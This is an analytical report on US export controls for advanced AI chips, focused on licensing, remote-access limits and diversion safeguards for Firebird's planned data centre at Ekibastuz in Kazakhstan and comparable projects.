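The table assumes that no company from a restricted country owns the buyer or uses much of the computing power. The table can also change at short notice. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS can also notify a company in writing that a particular shipment needs a licence.

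For Central Asia and Armenia, the chances of approval depend partly on who applies. Under the review policy that Mondaq described in 2024, BIS presumed approval for end users headquartered in the United States or in an A:5 or A:6 country, and denial for companies from D:5 countries and Macau. A Kazakh or Armenian company is in neither group, so BIS would presumably judge its application on the facts. If the policy still stands, Firebird, an American company, would find approval easier to get than Kazakhtelecom would. BIS amended the surrounding provisions in November 2026, so applicants would need to check the current wording.

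BIS has been more explicit about the five countries added in November. It considers the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS on enforcement. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan would benefit from preparing evidence on the same points.

### Who owns the buyer?

A restricted-country company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. D:5 includes China, Russia, Belarus and Iran, and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong. Such a company needs a licence for advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, even in Finland. A firm registered in Astana and run by Kazakh managers is still a restricted-country company if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Moscow or Beijing.

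The official table is the place to check a country's status, because lists in law firms' alerts go out of date. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still lists Cambodia as restricted, although BIS (2026) removed it from D:5 in February.

This question matters at Ekibastuz because Gaw Capital, a Hong Kong investor, has a preliminary agreement for the second phase. If its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Hong Kong, chips bought for it or its subsidiaries would count as chips for a restricted-country company. Financing the building is less of a problem than owning the chips inside it, but a chip supplier will want to see the ownership chart in either case.

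BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations that face stricter controls. In September 2025 it extended those controls to any company in which listed parties own at least 50%, but it later suspended this rule. Under BIS (2025), the suspension ends on 9 November 2026 unless BIS prolongs it, so an exporter needs to check whether the rule is in force. While the rule is suspended, the Entity List controls do not apply to a subsidiary that is not itself listed.

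BIS normally presumes that it will deny restricted-country companies a licence, but since January 2026 there has been an exception for some sales to China and Macau. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. They include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). An applicant must show that:

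- the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to US customers;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips.

The newest chips don't qualify. National Law Review estimates the TPP of Nvidia's B300 at 54,000, more than two and a half times that of the MI325X. Among the chips that do qualify, BIS may license an H200 for sale to a company in Shanghai, yet an operator in Kazakhstan needs BIS's permission to rent a large number of H200s to the same company.

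### Who will use the computing power?

Two controls apply to customers who rent chips in someone else's data centre. The older one, from 2023, covers chips exported "for" a restricted-country company. BIS now interprets this to include any data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power, however small the site. For example, if a restricted-country company rents 60 of a site's 100 chips, the supplier needed a licence to deliver them to the operator.

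The remote access rule of November 2026 adds a limit on quantity. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. The rule refers to access, so chips that a customer has reserved but left idle probably count.

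The limit is smaller than it sounds. National Law Review converted it into an equivalent amount of hardware, and the last column below compares the result with a site of 45,000 chips. With B300s, such a site would draw about 154 megawatts, slightly less than the power planned for Firebird's first building at Ekibastuz.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Share of a 45,000-chip site |
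| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.7% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 0.7% |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 0.5% |

Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 B300 GPUs. Three racks come to about 11.7 million TPP and four to about 15.6 million, so an operator can rent three racks to a restricted customer but not four. If the chip's official TPP were 3% higher than the estimate, three racks would also exceed the limit, so an operator that plans to rent out three should get the TPP from Nvidia in writing.

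With their share of cooling and other equipment, 223 such chips draw about 0.8 megawatts. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Because the rule sets the limit in computing power, the permitted number of chips will fall with each faster generation.

**Linked data centres.** An operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work between sites. The rule adds up access across data centres that share resources, balance workloads and copy data so as to work as one, and a digital connection is enough. If Firebird ran its Armenian and Kazakh sites as a single pool and gave a Russian company 120 B300s in each, the company would have 240, which is over the limit. The backup site that an inference service needs can therefore cause the rule to count both sites together.

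Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not settle whether an operator must also add together the access it gives to separate restricted companies. Until BIS clarifies this, the safe course is to count all of it together. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 150 B300s each would then together require a licence, though neither would alone.

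**Customers who act for someone else.** The rule also covers access "for" a restricted-country company. BIS applies this to an unrestricted customer that trains AI models for such a company, takes part in their training or provides models to it. (The rule says "super intelligence" but means ordinary AI.) If a Kazakh software firm rents 1,000 B300s and uses 300 of them to train a model for a Russian bank, those 300 are over the limit. Russian customers may be a harder problem for a Kazakh operator than the Chinese customers who have drawn public attention, because the Kazakh and Russian economies are closely connected.

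Each client's share of computing is hardest to measure when a company provides models. The company may serve one model from the same chips to thousands of clients, a few of them Chinese or Russian, and their shares change by the minute. An operator needs a method for estimating these shares, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to document the method they use.

A supplier breaks the rule only if it knows about the restricted use, but US export rules count awareness of a high probability of that use as knowledge. BIS expects the supplier to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre's operator won't or can't answer, the supplier is treated as having knowledge unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rule as covering control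 as well as ownership, so if a Chinese minority shareholder appoints a customer's management, that customer deserves a closer look.

An operator that promises its tenants confidentiality should make sure the contract allows it to answer these questions. Kazakhtelecom's promise to keep Kazakh companies and security services out of tenants' data need not conflict with this, because BIS is asking who the tenants are and who owns them. A host country whose law barred operators from disclosing who owns their customers would have a serious problem.

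**Changes after delivery.** An operator that starts with permitted customers and later exceeds the limit by serving restricted ones needs a separate licence for this in-country transfer, even if it had no part in the original import. This also applies to American operators abroad. Suppliers that ship without a licence must now warn the recipient of these requirements in writing. A licence to bring chips into Kazakhstan should not be taken as permission to rent them to any customer.

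**Recommendation systems.** No licence is needed if the restricted company uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that also generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. Katten has found that BIS's introduction to the rule contradicts this exemption, because it gives existing operators 90 days and then requires a licence. An operator should get an answer from BIS before it signs a long contract with, for example, a Chinese video platform.

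**Existing arrangements.** Data centres that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Filing an application by then is not enough. BIS has not defined "significant" for this purpose, although the term seems to mean the same 12,000,000 TPP. BIS also has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer. The buildings at Ekibastuz have no customers yet, so this period does not cover them.

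BIS will consider applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to direct sales, but it has not published the factors it will weigh. None of the usual licence exceptions applies. National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. Renting 1,000 B300s may therefore be legally simpler for a Chinese company in Texas than in Kazakhstan.

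### The four questions applied to some typical cases

| Case | Licence? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firebird ships B300s to Ekibastuz for European customers | Yes | Kazakhstan is in D:1 |
| A Malaysian company buys B300s for Johor | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five added countries |
| An American company ships B300s to its own site in Johor, for American customers | No | US headquarters; the supplier reports monthly |
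| A Finnish company buys B300s for Finland and rents 200 to a Chinese company | No, if that is under half of the site | 200 chips come to 10.8 million TPP |
| The same company rents out 300 | Yes | 300 chips come to 16.2 million TPP |
| A Chinese company's Finnish subsidiary buys ten B300s | Yes, and probably refused | Its ultimate parent is in D:5 |
| An approved UAE company rents 300 B300s to a Chinese company | Yes | Its approval does not cover restricted uses |

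### How the rules reached this point

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 to keep them from China's military. A year later it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 to stop buyers from passing chips on to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The countries of Central Asia came under the chip controls then, as possible transit routes. The requirement based on a company's headquarters followed in November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

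In its last week, the Biden administration replaced this selective system with a worldwide one, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a licence requirement for exporting chips to any country and a new control on the weights, or internal numbers, of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule divided countries into three tiers: close allies could get chips fairly freely, countries under arms embargoes could get almost none, and the large group in between, which included Kazakhstan, faced caps.

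Buyers in the middle tier had two main ways to avoid the caps. A customer could import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. For larger projects, BIS offered to approve data centre companies in advance. A company from a closely allied country could get a single approval for most of the world, while others needed one for each country, according to JD Supra.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in place for 18 months. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, considered the announcement itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. Exporters were unsure which older controls still applied. BIS told them in May 2026 that it was enforcing the licence requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, and for restricted-country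 companies everywhere. The same guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers, caps, advance approvals for data centres and control on model weights. For a Kazakh project, this removed the cap but left no automatic allowance for small orders. The new rule is stricter in one respect, because the computing power that an operator may now rent to restricted-country companies without a licence is less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance for a single customer. The rule already applies, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

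### Whether BIS may regulate rented computing

The legal doubt is whether BIS can control a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. BIS first advised in 2009 that rented computing fell outside its rules, and reaffirmed that advice in 2014.

The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, has passed the House of Representatives but is still not law. The House passed it partly because of what many saw as a gap in BIS's powers, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Opponents of the rule can reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new statute if the existing one was enough.

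The argument for the rule is that it is tied to the chips. A supplier needs a licence to ship a chip if it knows the chip will serve a prohibited purpose, and BIS has long imposed conditions of that kind. For example, BIS requires a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods if a buyer in certain countries will use them in missiles. On this view, renting computing power to a Chinese company is just one way a data centre uses its chips. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The bill's history is weaker evidence than it seems, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, to avoid lawsuits.

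BIS's case is strongest for new shipments, where there is an export to regulate. It is weaker for chips already abroad when the rule came out, because BIS must argue that a new tenant amounts to a transfer of the hardware. It is weakest for services that began before the rule and have not changed since. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition the 90-day licences are supposed to lift.

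BIS's claim that the 2023 control always covered majority users of rented computing is also open to challenge. The 2023 text did not mention rented computing, and BIS's earlier advice suggested the opposite. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier deployments contestable. BIS wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves, but an operator that served such customers before November should talk to a lawyer before writing to BIS, as Katten also advises.

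A court ruling against BIS would matter more in Finland than in Kazakhstan, because in Finland the remote access rule is the main US control on which customers an ordinary operator serves. In Kazakhstan every shipment of advanced chips needs a licence anyway, so BIS could write limits on restricted customers into the licence and refuse to license the next shipment if the operator ignored them.

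## Obtaining a licence and keeping the chips from misuse

Firebird has a US licence to send 45,000 Nvidia chips to Ekibastuz, but neither the company nor BIS has published the licence's conditions. US law keeps licence applications confidential unless disclosure is in the national interest, so new applicants have to work out what the US government wants from rules for other countries and from the announcements of companies that succeeded.

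### What an applicant has to show

BIS shares applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which look for different risks. BIS's January 2026 rule on sales of older chips to China and Macau is the most detailed published guide to what they want. Under that rule, applicants must describe how the buyer screens its customers and protects the building. They must also commit the site to restricting rented computing so that unauthorised parties can't train or run models there, and list remote users from Russia, Belarus, China and five other places, including foreign companies with a parent in any of them.

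None of this formally applies to Kazakhstan. But the chips going to Ekibastuz are newer than any that the January rule allows into China, so BIS will probably ask at least as many questions about them.

BIS has rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule still suggests what licence applicants may need to do. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) advised data centre companies seeking advance approval under it to re-examine their compliance programmes and their business with arms-embargoed countries. A Kazakh company with Russian clients would have to do the same today.

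Very large orders may also require commitments from the host government. According to Kommersant's *Чипам монтируют систему контроля*, which cites Bloomberg, Washington considered a plan in 2026 that would let a company buy 200,000 or more chips only if its government gave security guarantees and promised comparable investment in American AI. Builders of large clusters might also have had to admit US inspectors. Firebird's licence for Kazakhstan covers less than a quarter of the 200,000-chip threshold.

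For a site like Ekibastuz, a sensible application would include:

- the buyer, its ultimate parent and everyone with a significant stake in either;
- the exact chip model, the quantity and the delivery schedule;
- the first customers, their owners and what they will use the chips for;
- who can enter the halls and who can administer the machines remotely;
- how the operator will notice if a customer's ownership or use changes;
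- a letter from the host government accepting inspections.

### Approvals so far

| Project | Approval | Chips | Published conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kazakhstan's first supercomputer | By 2025 | Probably 512 H200s | None |
| Microsoft in the UAE | September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Safeguards, without details |
| Firebird in Armenia, first phase | November 2025 | Not announced; 6,144 B200s specified for the site | None |
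| G42 (UAE) and Humain (Saudi Arabia) | November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each | Security and reporting, without details |
| Firebird in Armenia, second phase | Announced February 2026 | 41,000 GB300s | None |
| Firebird in Kazakhstan | By 8 August 2026 | 45,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs | None |

Kazakhstan's government first imported weaker Nvidia chips because it could get permission for those, as deputy minister Kanysh Tuleushin explained in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан закупил чипы почти на 50 млн долларов для суперкомпьютера*. It then ordered H200s for $40–50 million. Tuleushin considered the permission to import them more important than the payment terms. He spoke of 64 "clusters", probably meaning servers with eight chips each, which would make 512 H200s. TRT Global's *Казахстан получил первый ИИ-суперкомпьютер* puts the machine's performance at about two exaflops, which fits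 that number at Nvidia's highest speed rating for the chip. The ministry did not name the supplier, but it had signed an agreement on such a cluster with Presight, a company in the G42 group.

The first UAE approvals went to American companies. In October 2025 Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported licences worth several billion dollars for Oracle and other American customers. Microsoft disclosed a month later that it had obtained its own licences in September. Its figure of 60,400 chips needs careful reading because it is in A100 equivalents. The A100 dates from 2020, and Microsoft was shipping GB300s. If Microsoft converted by TPP, which is 4,992 for an A100, the figure amounts to only about 5,600 GB300s.

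In November 2025 the US extended its approvals to Gulf companies. The Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent each, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not describe. G42 may already have agreed to stop working with China in return for American technology, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*. By mid-2026 G42 could buy chips freely for at least nine months.

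### Firebird in Armenia and Kazakhstan

Armenia is the closest precedent for Kazakhstan, because the company, the chip supplier and the type of chip are the same. Firebird launched publicly in June 2025 and received its first licence five months later. Firebird (2025) credited the US Commerce Secretary, the State Department and BIS, among others, and pointed to a memorandum on AI and semiconductors that Armenia and the United States had signed in August 2025. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan personally asked President Trump to speed up the approval, presenting it as part of the peace deal between Armenia and Azerbaijan, according to The Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *Nvidia Chip Transfer Approved, Major AI Project ‘Confidently’ Moving Forward* (2025).

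The second licence came about three months after the first. US Vice President JD Vance announced it in Yerevan, as Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject* reports. The licence added 41,000 GB300s and took the project from $500 million to $4 billion. Firebird then expected to have about 50,000 GPUs in 2026, which suggests the first licence covered around 9,000.

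The site at Hrazdan opened on 8 August 2026. The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region’s biggest AI factory* gives its specification as 6,144 B200s and 15 megawatts. In June Firebird planned to exceed 100,000 GPUs in Armenia by the end of 2027, but by the opening the target was 70,000. That is still about 23,000 more than the chips specified for the first building and those covered by the second licence combined. Some of the new chips will also be the newer Rubin type, but the second licence names GB300s. Export licences cover particular products and quantities, so Firebird probably needs at least one more licence.

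The date of the Kazakh licence is less clear. Firebird did not mention a US licence when it announced its June 2026 agreements with Kazakhstan, but on 8 August Firebird (2026) announced that it had export authorisation from BIS for Kazakhstan. BIS therefore probably approved the exports between mid-June and early August, although Firebird may have left an earlier approval out of its June announcement. The number of chips, 45,000, became public in the autumn. UA.News' *Firebird.ai receives license for 45,000 Nvidia GPUs for Kazakhstan* cites Nvidia's blog on the project and names the company carrying it out as Firebird AI KZ Ltd., Firebird's Kazakh unit.

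The 45,000 licensed chips fit within the 125 megawatts that Firebird has reserved. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips alone draw 63 megawatts, and Epoch AI's multipliers for the rest of the servers and the network raise the IT power to at most about 110 megawatts. But officials have promised 100,000 GPUs, and this licence covers less than half of them. ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* reports that Kazakhtelecom already runs 400 H200s and 480 B300s in Astana and Almaty, so Kazakh companies can get advanced chips too, at least in the hundreds.

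### What the approved projects have in common

Except for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, the buyer in every project in the table was an American company or a Gulf national champion. The Armenian and Gulf approvals also followed a technology agreement with Washington. Most hosts received a modest number of chips at first and more once the relationship was established. Experience also helps, and Firebird expected to use what it had learned in Armenia elsewhere. OC Media reports that its chief executive told Bloomberg the company could keep to the standards in other markets "now that we've figured out the [export] standards".

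American customers may have helped Armenia get its licence. OC Media, citing Bloomberg, reports that 80% of the Armenian capacity is for US companies and 20% for local ones. If the licence requires that split, Kazakhstan can't count on using its own cluster freely, but neither government has confirmed such a condition for either country.

These are all success stories, because companies rarely announce a refusal. Data on sales to Chinese companies, released by a committee of the US House of Representatives in November 2026, give a better view of the process. *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) reports that of 54 applications, BIS had approved 21, refused one, returned nine without action and left 23 pending. BIS returned without action all five applications to supply ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud units in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.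 Those five applications covered more than 1.1 million chips. An applicant from Kazakhstan has far better prospects than ByteDance, but it too may wait months and get no decision.

A lender or customer at Ekibastuz should ask Firebird for details that are not public, including the licence's expiry date, the exact chip models, the permitted users, the inspection terms and whether replacement chips are covered. Firebird can show them the licence in confidence. If it won't, they can't tell whether their own plans for the chips are lawful.

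### Safeguards inside the site

**Customer screening.** The operator identifies each customer, checks it against US lists and asks what it will use the chips for. Suppliers must now keep records of these checks, according to National Law Review. Screening catches restricted companies that apply under their own names and discourages some others from trying. It misses customers who lie about the work or take on a restricted client after signing. The operator can catch more of these cases by repeating the checks and comparing the stated purpose with the pattern of use. If a company that rented chips to run a customer-service chatbot keeps 2,000 of them fully busy for six weeks, it appears to be training a large model.

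**Ownership checks** trace a customer's shareholders up to the ultimate parent company. They work well where company registers are reliable, but poorly where nominees hold the shares or someone controls the company through a private contract.

A large tenant deserves the most attention. Tuleushin said one Kazakh technology company offered to rent the country's entire first H200 cluster. The cluster's 512 chips total 8.1 million TPP, which is below the limit in the remote access rule, but a single tenant would be using more than half of the site. Under BIS's interpretation of its older rule, the chips would have needed a licence covering that tenant if the company had a Chinese or Russian parent.

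**Inventories and inspections.** At 72 chips to a rack, 45,000 chips fill exactly 625 racks, which a small team can count in a day or two. A full count is worthwhile because if ten racks were missing, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of discovering none of the gaps. Counting racks is not enough, however. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company, and alleged that the scheme used dummy servers to deceive auditors. An inspector should therefore also match serial numbers to the supplier's records and have the machines run a calculation. Even a perfect inventory shows only that the chips are there, not who is using them over the network.

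**Location verification** continuously checks that chips have not moved. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but only someone who has extracted its key can make it seem nearer. Nvidia announced optional software of this kind in December 2025. It would detect racks that had moved from Ekibastuz to Shanghai if someone switched them on and connected them, but not a customer in Shanghai remotely using racks that had stayed in Ekibastuz.

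Both Firebird and Kazakhtelecom staff need vetting at Ekibastuz, because the Kazakhtelecom technicians who repair a coolant pump will work near Firebird's chips. Vetting finds criminal records and declared links to foreign governments, but it is much worse at finding people whom an intelligence service recruits or threatens later. Sites therefore also limit what one person can do alone, for example by requiring two people to remove a server or change access rights.

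**Protection of model weights.** A customer that runs its model at Ekibastuz has to store the weights there, and a thief who copied them could run the model anywhere. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy over an ordinary 10-gigabit link in about 13 minutes. If the operator limits the model servers to 100 megabits a second of outgoing traffic, copying takes 22 hours and is easier to notice. Many services could tolerate this limit because text answers are small, but one that produces video could not. Customers can also encrypt the weights and use chips that keep them encrypted in memory, which protects against most staff but not against a flaw in the chip or a stolen administrator's password. BIS dropped its export control on weights in November 2026, so customers may have to write these protections into their own contracts.

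### Attacks on the building

Fences, guards and cameras protect against thieves and saboteurs but not against drones and missiles, which became a practical concern for data centres in March 2026. Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. The attacks cut power, and water used to fight fires caused some of the damage. Amazon had designed its UAE region so that customers could switch to a second site if one failed, but the attack disabled two at once.

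The later approvals for the UAE suggest that the Gulf remains a workable location. But a backup in the same city or country gives little protection in a war, so an operator needs one in another country. Firebird could use data centres in Armenia and Kazakhstan as backups for each other, although BIS may then count them as linked.

Ekibastuz has not been part of the conflict with Iran. Its weak point is that the first buildings share a substation and depend on nearby power stations, so an attack or accident could stop the cluster without damaging any chips.

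### What the diversion cases show

The best-documented route to China runs through resellers. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, 400 A100s reached China, and authorities stopped later shipments of newer chips. In the far larger Super Micro case, servers worth about $2.5 billion went to the Southeast Asian company. In both cases prosecutors allege that the named buyer was never the real destination.

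The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese companies get around the controls. Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming company. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion. The officials' suspicion and Nvidia's statement could both be partly right, because the chips can be at their declared location while the people using them are in China. An operator at Ekibastuz could run into the same problem.

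Central Asia has its own record of diversion, mostly to Russia. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Western electronics that could no longer go to Russia directly began to arrive through neighbouring countries. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Kazakhstan's exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia had risen from about $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022. Kazakhstan and Russia belong to the same customs union, so their border has no routine customs checks. Kazakhstan introduced an online system to track goods in 2023, but small consignments remain hard to follow.

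Kazakhstan's record of semiconductor exports to Russia is poor evidence that anyone will remove the chips from the data centre at Ekibastuz. In that trade, many small companies buy ordinary components, sell them on and disappear. Firebird would have one supplier, one address and 625 racks that weigh more than a tonne each and need special cooling. The chips are also far more expensive. At the roughly $4 billion planned for equipment in the first phase, each costs about $89,000 installed, so all of Kazakhstan's reported semiconductor exports to Russia in 2022 were worth about as much as 42 of them.

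It is better evidence about three other risks. First, chips are easier to divert before installation, in a warehouse or on a lorry, so the supplier should compare what it shipped with what the operator installed. Second, they become vulnerable again in four or five years, when Firebird replaces them and tens of thousands of used chips are for sale inside a customs union with Russia, though each sale would still need US permission. Third, the people who set up trading companies in Almaty to hide a Russian buyer of electronics could do the same for a Russian customer of a data centre. An operator can't detect that by counting racks, so I would put additional security money into customer screening before more cameras.

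### Screening a Russian customer

In November 2026 Kazakhstan publicly welcomed Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Yandex, its largest internet company. Neither is known to have sought access to the chips at Ekibastuz. They are useful to compare because both develop AI models and have their headquarters in Moscow, yet the answer to whether each could be given access differs.

Sberbank is the simpler case because the operator doesn't need to calculate total processing performance (TPP). The Russian state controls the bank, and the US Treasury placed it under full blocking sanctions in April 2022. While these apply, Firebird, as an American company, can't rent chips to Sberbank, or to any company at least half owned by it, without the Treasury's permission.

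If Yandex's subsidiary in Kazakhstan asked for 200 B300s instead, the operator would check the sanctions list first and then the export rules. Russia is among the 22 countries whose companies the remote access rule covers, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule would cover the subsidiary despite its Kazakh registration, because its ultimate parent is in Moscow.

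Outdated ownership records can lead an operator to misjudge a customer. Yandex had a Dutch parent until July 2024, when the parent sold the Russian business to Russian investors. An operator that relied on an old company profile would clear Yandex by mistake. It could also wrongly reject the former parent, now an Amsterdam-based AI cloud company called Nebius, because of the shared history.

The request is just below the limit in the remote access rule, so that rule alone would not require a licence. But if BIS adds customers together, 23 more B300s for any other restricted customer would take the total over the limit. Firebird's own licence may also exclude Russian users entirely. The exemption for recommendation systems could cover ranking songs in a music app, but not training a language model. The operator should therefore refuse the request or get a written answer from BIS.

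A local intermediary that builds models for several clients would be harder to judge. The contract should require the intermediary to disclose whether any client is Russian and what share of the computing that client uses, and to allow an audit.

Screening can also be too strict. Many Russian technology workers have moved to Kazakhstan since 2022, and some have founded companies there. A firm headquartered in Almaty, with no Russian parent and an owner who lives in the city, is not a restricted-country company just because the owner has a Russian passport. If the owner still lives in Moscow, the operator needs to ask more questions, because BIS wants to know about ownership or control by people located in restricted countries.

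### If a licence is breached, suspended or not renewed

An expired licence does the least damage. US export licences usually last four years and authorise shipments, so chips that arrived before expiry can normally stay and keep working under the licence's conditions. But the site can no longer expand, and it may have trouble replacing broken chips. If 3% of the chips at Ekibastuz failed each year, Firebird would need 1,350 replacements. An operator should apply for a new licence well before the old one ends, especially since the next generation of chips will probably need one.

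BIS may revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. If it suspended Firebird's licence after the company had received 20,000 of its 45,000 chips, Firebird would have a half-empty building and a loan sized for a full one. Lenders can reduce that risk by releasing money as the chips arrive.

Civil fines for a breach can reach twice the value of the transaction, and wilful breaches can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American goods. US rules prohibit anyone from knowingly using or servicing goods involved in a breach. An American repair team might therefore have to stop work on the affected racks, and innocent customers might have to stop using them, until BIS gave permission.

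The operator's best protection is to find a problem early and report it, because BIS generally treats voluntary disclosure as a reason for a lighter penalty. An operator can stop a breach quickly only if its contracts let it cut off a customer at once, without waiting for a court.

The US government probably could not switch the cluster off remotely. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, and a host government that seized the site could keep the machines running for a time. But it would lose deliveries, repairs and some software, and most foreign customers would leave as a result. Firebird is behind the licences for both Armenia and Kazakhstan, so a serious breach at Ekibastuz in Kazakhstan could also stop deliveries to Hrazdan in Armenia, even if the Hrazdan site had followed every rule.

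## How alliances and rivalries change the risk of a site

A cluster at Ekibastuz will need more than one US export licence. Its backers have discussed contracts of 10 to 20 years, but AI chips need replacing every four or five, so a site that runs for 20 years will probably need at least three licences after the first. If each application had a 90% chance of success, the chance of all three being approved would be 73%. BIS will decide the later applications under different presidents, and relations between the United States and Kazakhstan may have changed by then.

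A host's foreign policy also affects who will rent the chips and who could cut the site off. An American AI company may avoid a building full of Chinese network equipment, and a Chinese company can rent only a small amount of computing without US permission. The US government can stop deliveries and repairs. Russia could disrupt Kazakhstan's power, its data routes and the oil exports that pay for much of its budget.

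### Allies, technology partners and countries that deal with everyone

The safest hosts are usually treaty allies, which the United States has promised to defend. Most buyers in Finland, a NATO member, need no licence for advanced chips. But a defence treaty doesn't guarantee licence-free access, and BIS added Thailand, also a treaty ally, to the licence list in November 2026. Earlier that year, the Commerce Department planned a rule that would have made chips harder to get even for close allies, then withdrew it. A former official quoted in Freifeld's *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

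The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Armenia have technology agreements with the United States instead. These governments make specific promises about security or investment, and the US approves chips for particular companies. The arrangement can work quickly, but it depends on a bargain that a later US administration may not value.

Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan try to work with every major power. Kazakhstan calls this a multi-vector policy and has followed it since the 1990s. According to the Belfer Center's *Kazakhstan*, the country's foreign policy concept for 2020–2030 describes relations with Russia as allied, with China as a comprehensive strategic partnership and with the United States as a strategic partnership. These terms formally rank the United States, which controls exports of the chips, below Russia and China.

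Some countries work with both the United States and China. The UAE has a technology agreement with Washington but increasingly works with China on AI too (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Kazakhstan also has a technology agreement with the United States, so its dealings with China have caused more concern in Washington than Uzbekistan's have.

### How Kazakhstan joined both initiatives

The current American interest in Kazakhstan dates largely from November 2025, when President Trump hosted the leaders of the five Central Asian countries at the White House in a format called C5+1 (the five countries plus the United States). Trump announced more than $130 billion in commercial deals, including aircraft purchases from Boeing, according to Boston 25 News' *Rubio is in Uzbekistan to promote US ties and trade with Central Asia*. Jamestown Foundation's *C5+1 Summit Elevates U.S. Engagement With Central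 Asia* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to visit all five countries in 2026 and that the administration considered repealing Soviet-era trade restrictions.

At the summit, Kazakhstan joined the Abraham Accords, under which Muslim-majority countries establish or deepen ties with Israel. It gave up little by joining because it already recognised Israel. The same month, it agreed to a $1.1 billion tungsten venture with an American company, which will own 70% of the venture. China controls more than 80% of the world's tungsten supply, so the United States had a strong reason to take part.

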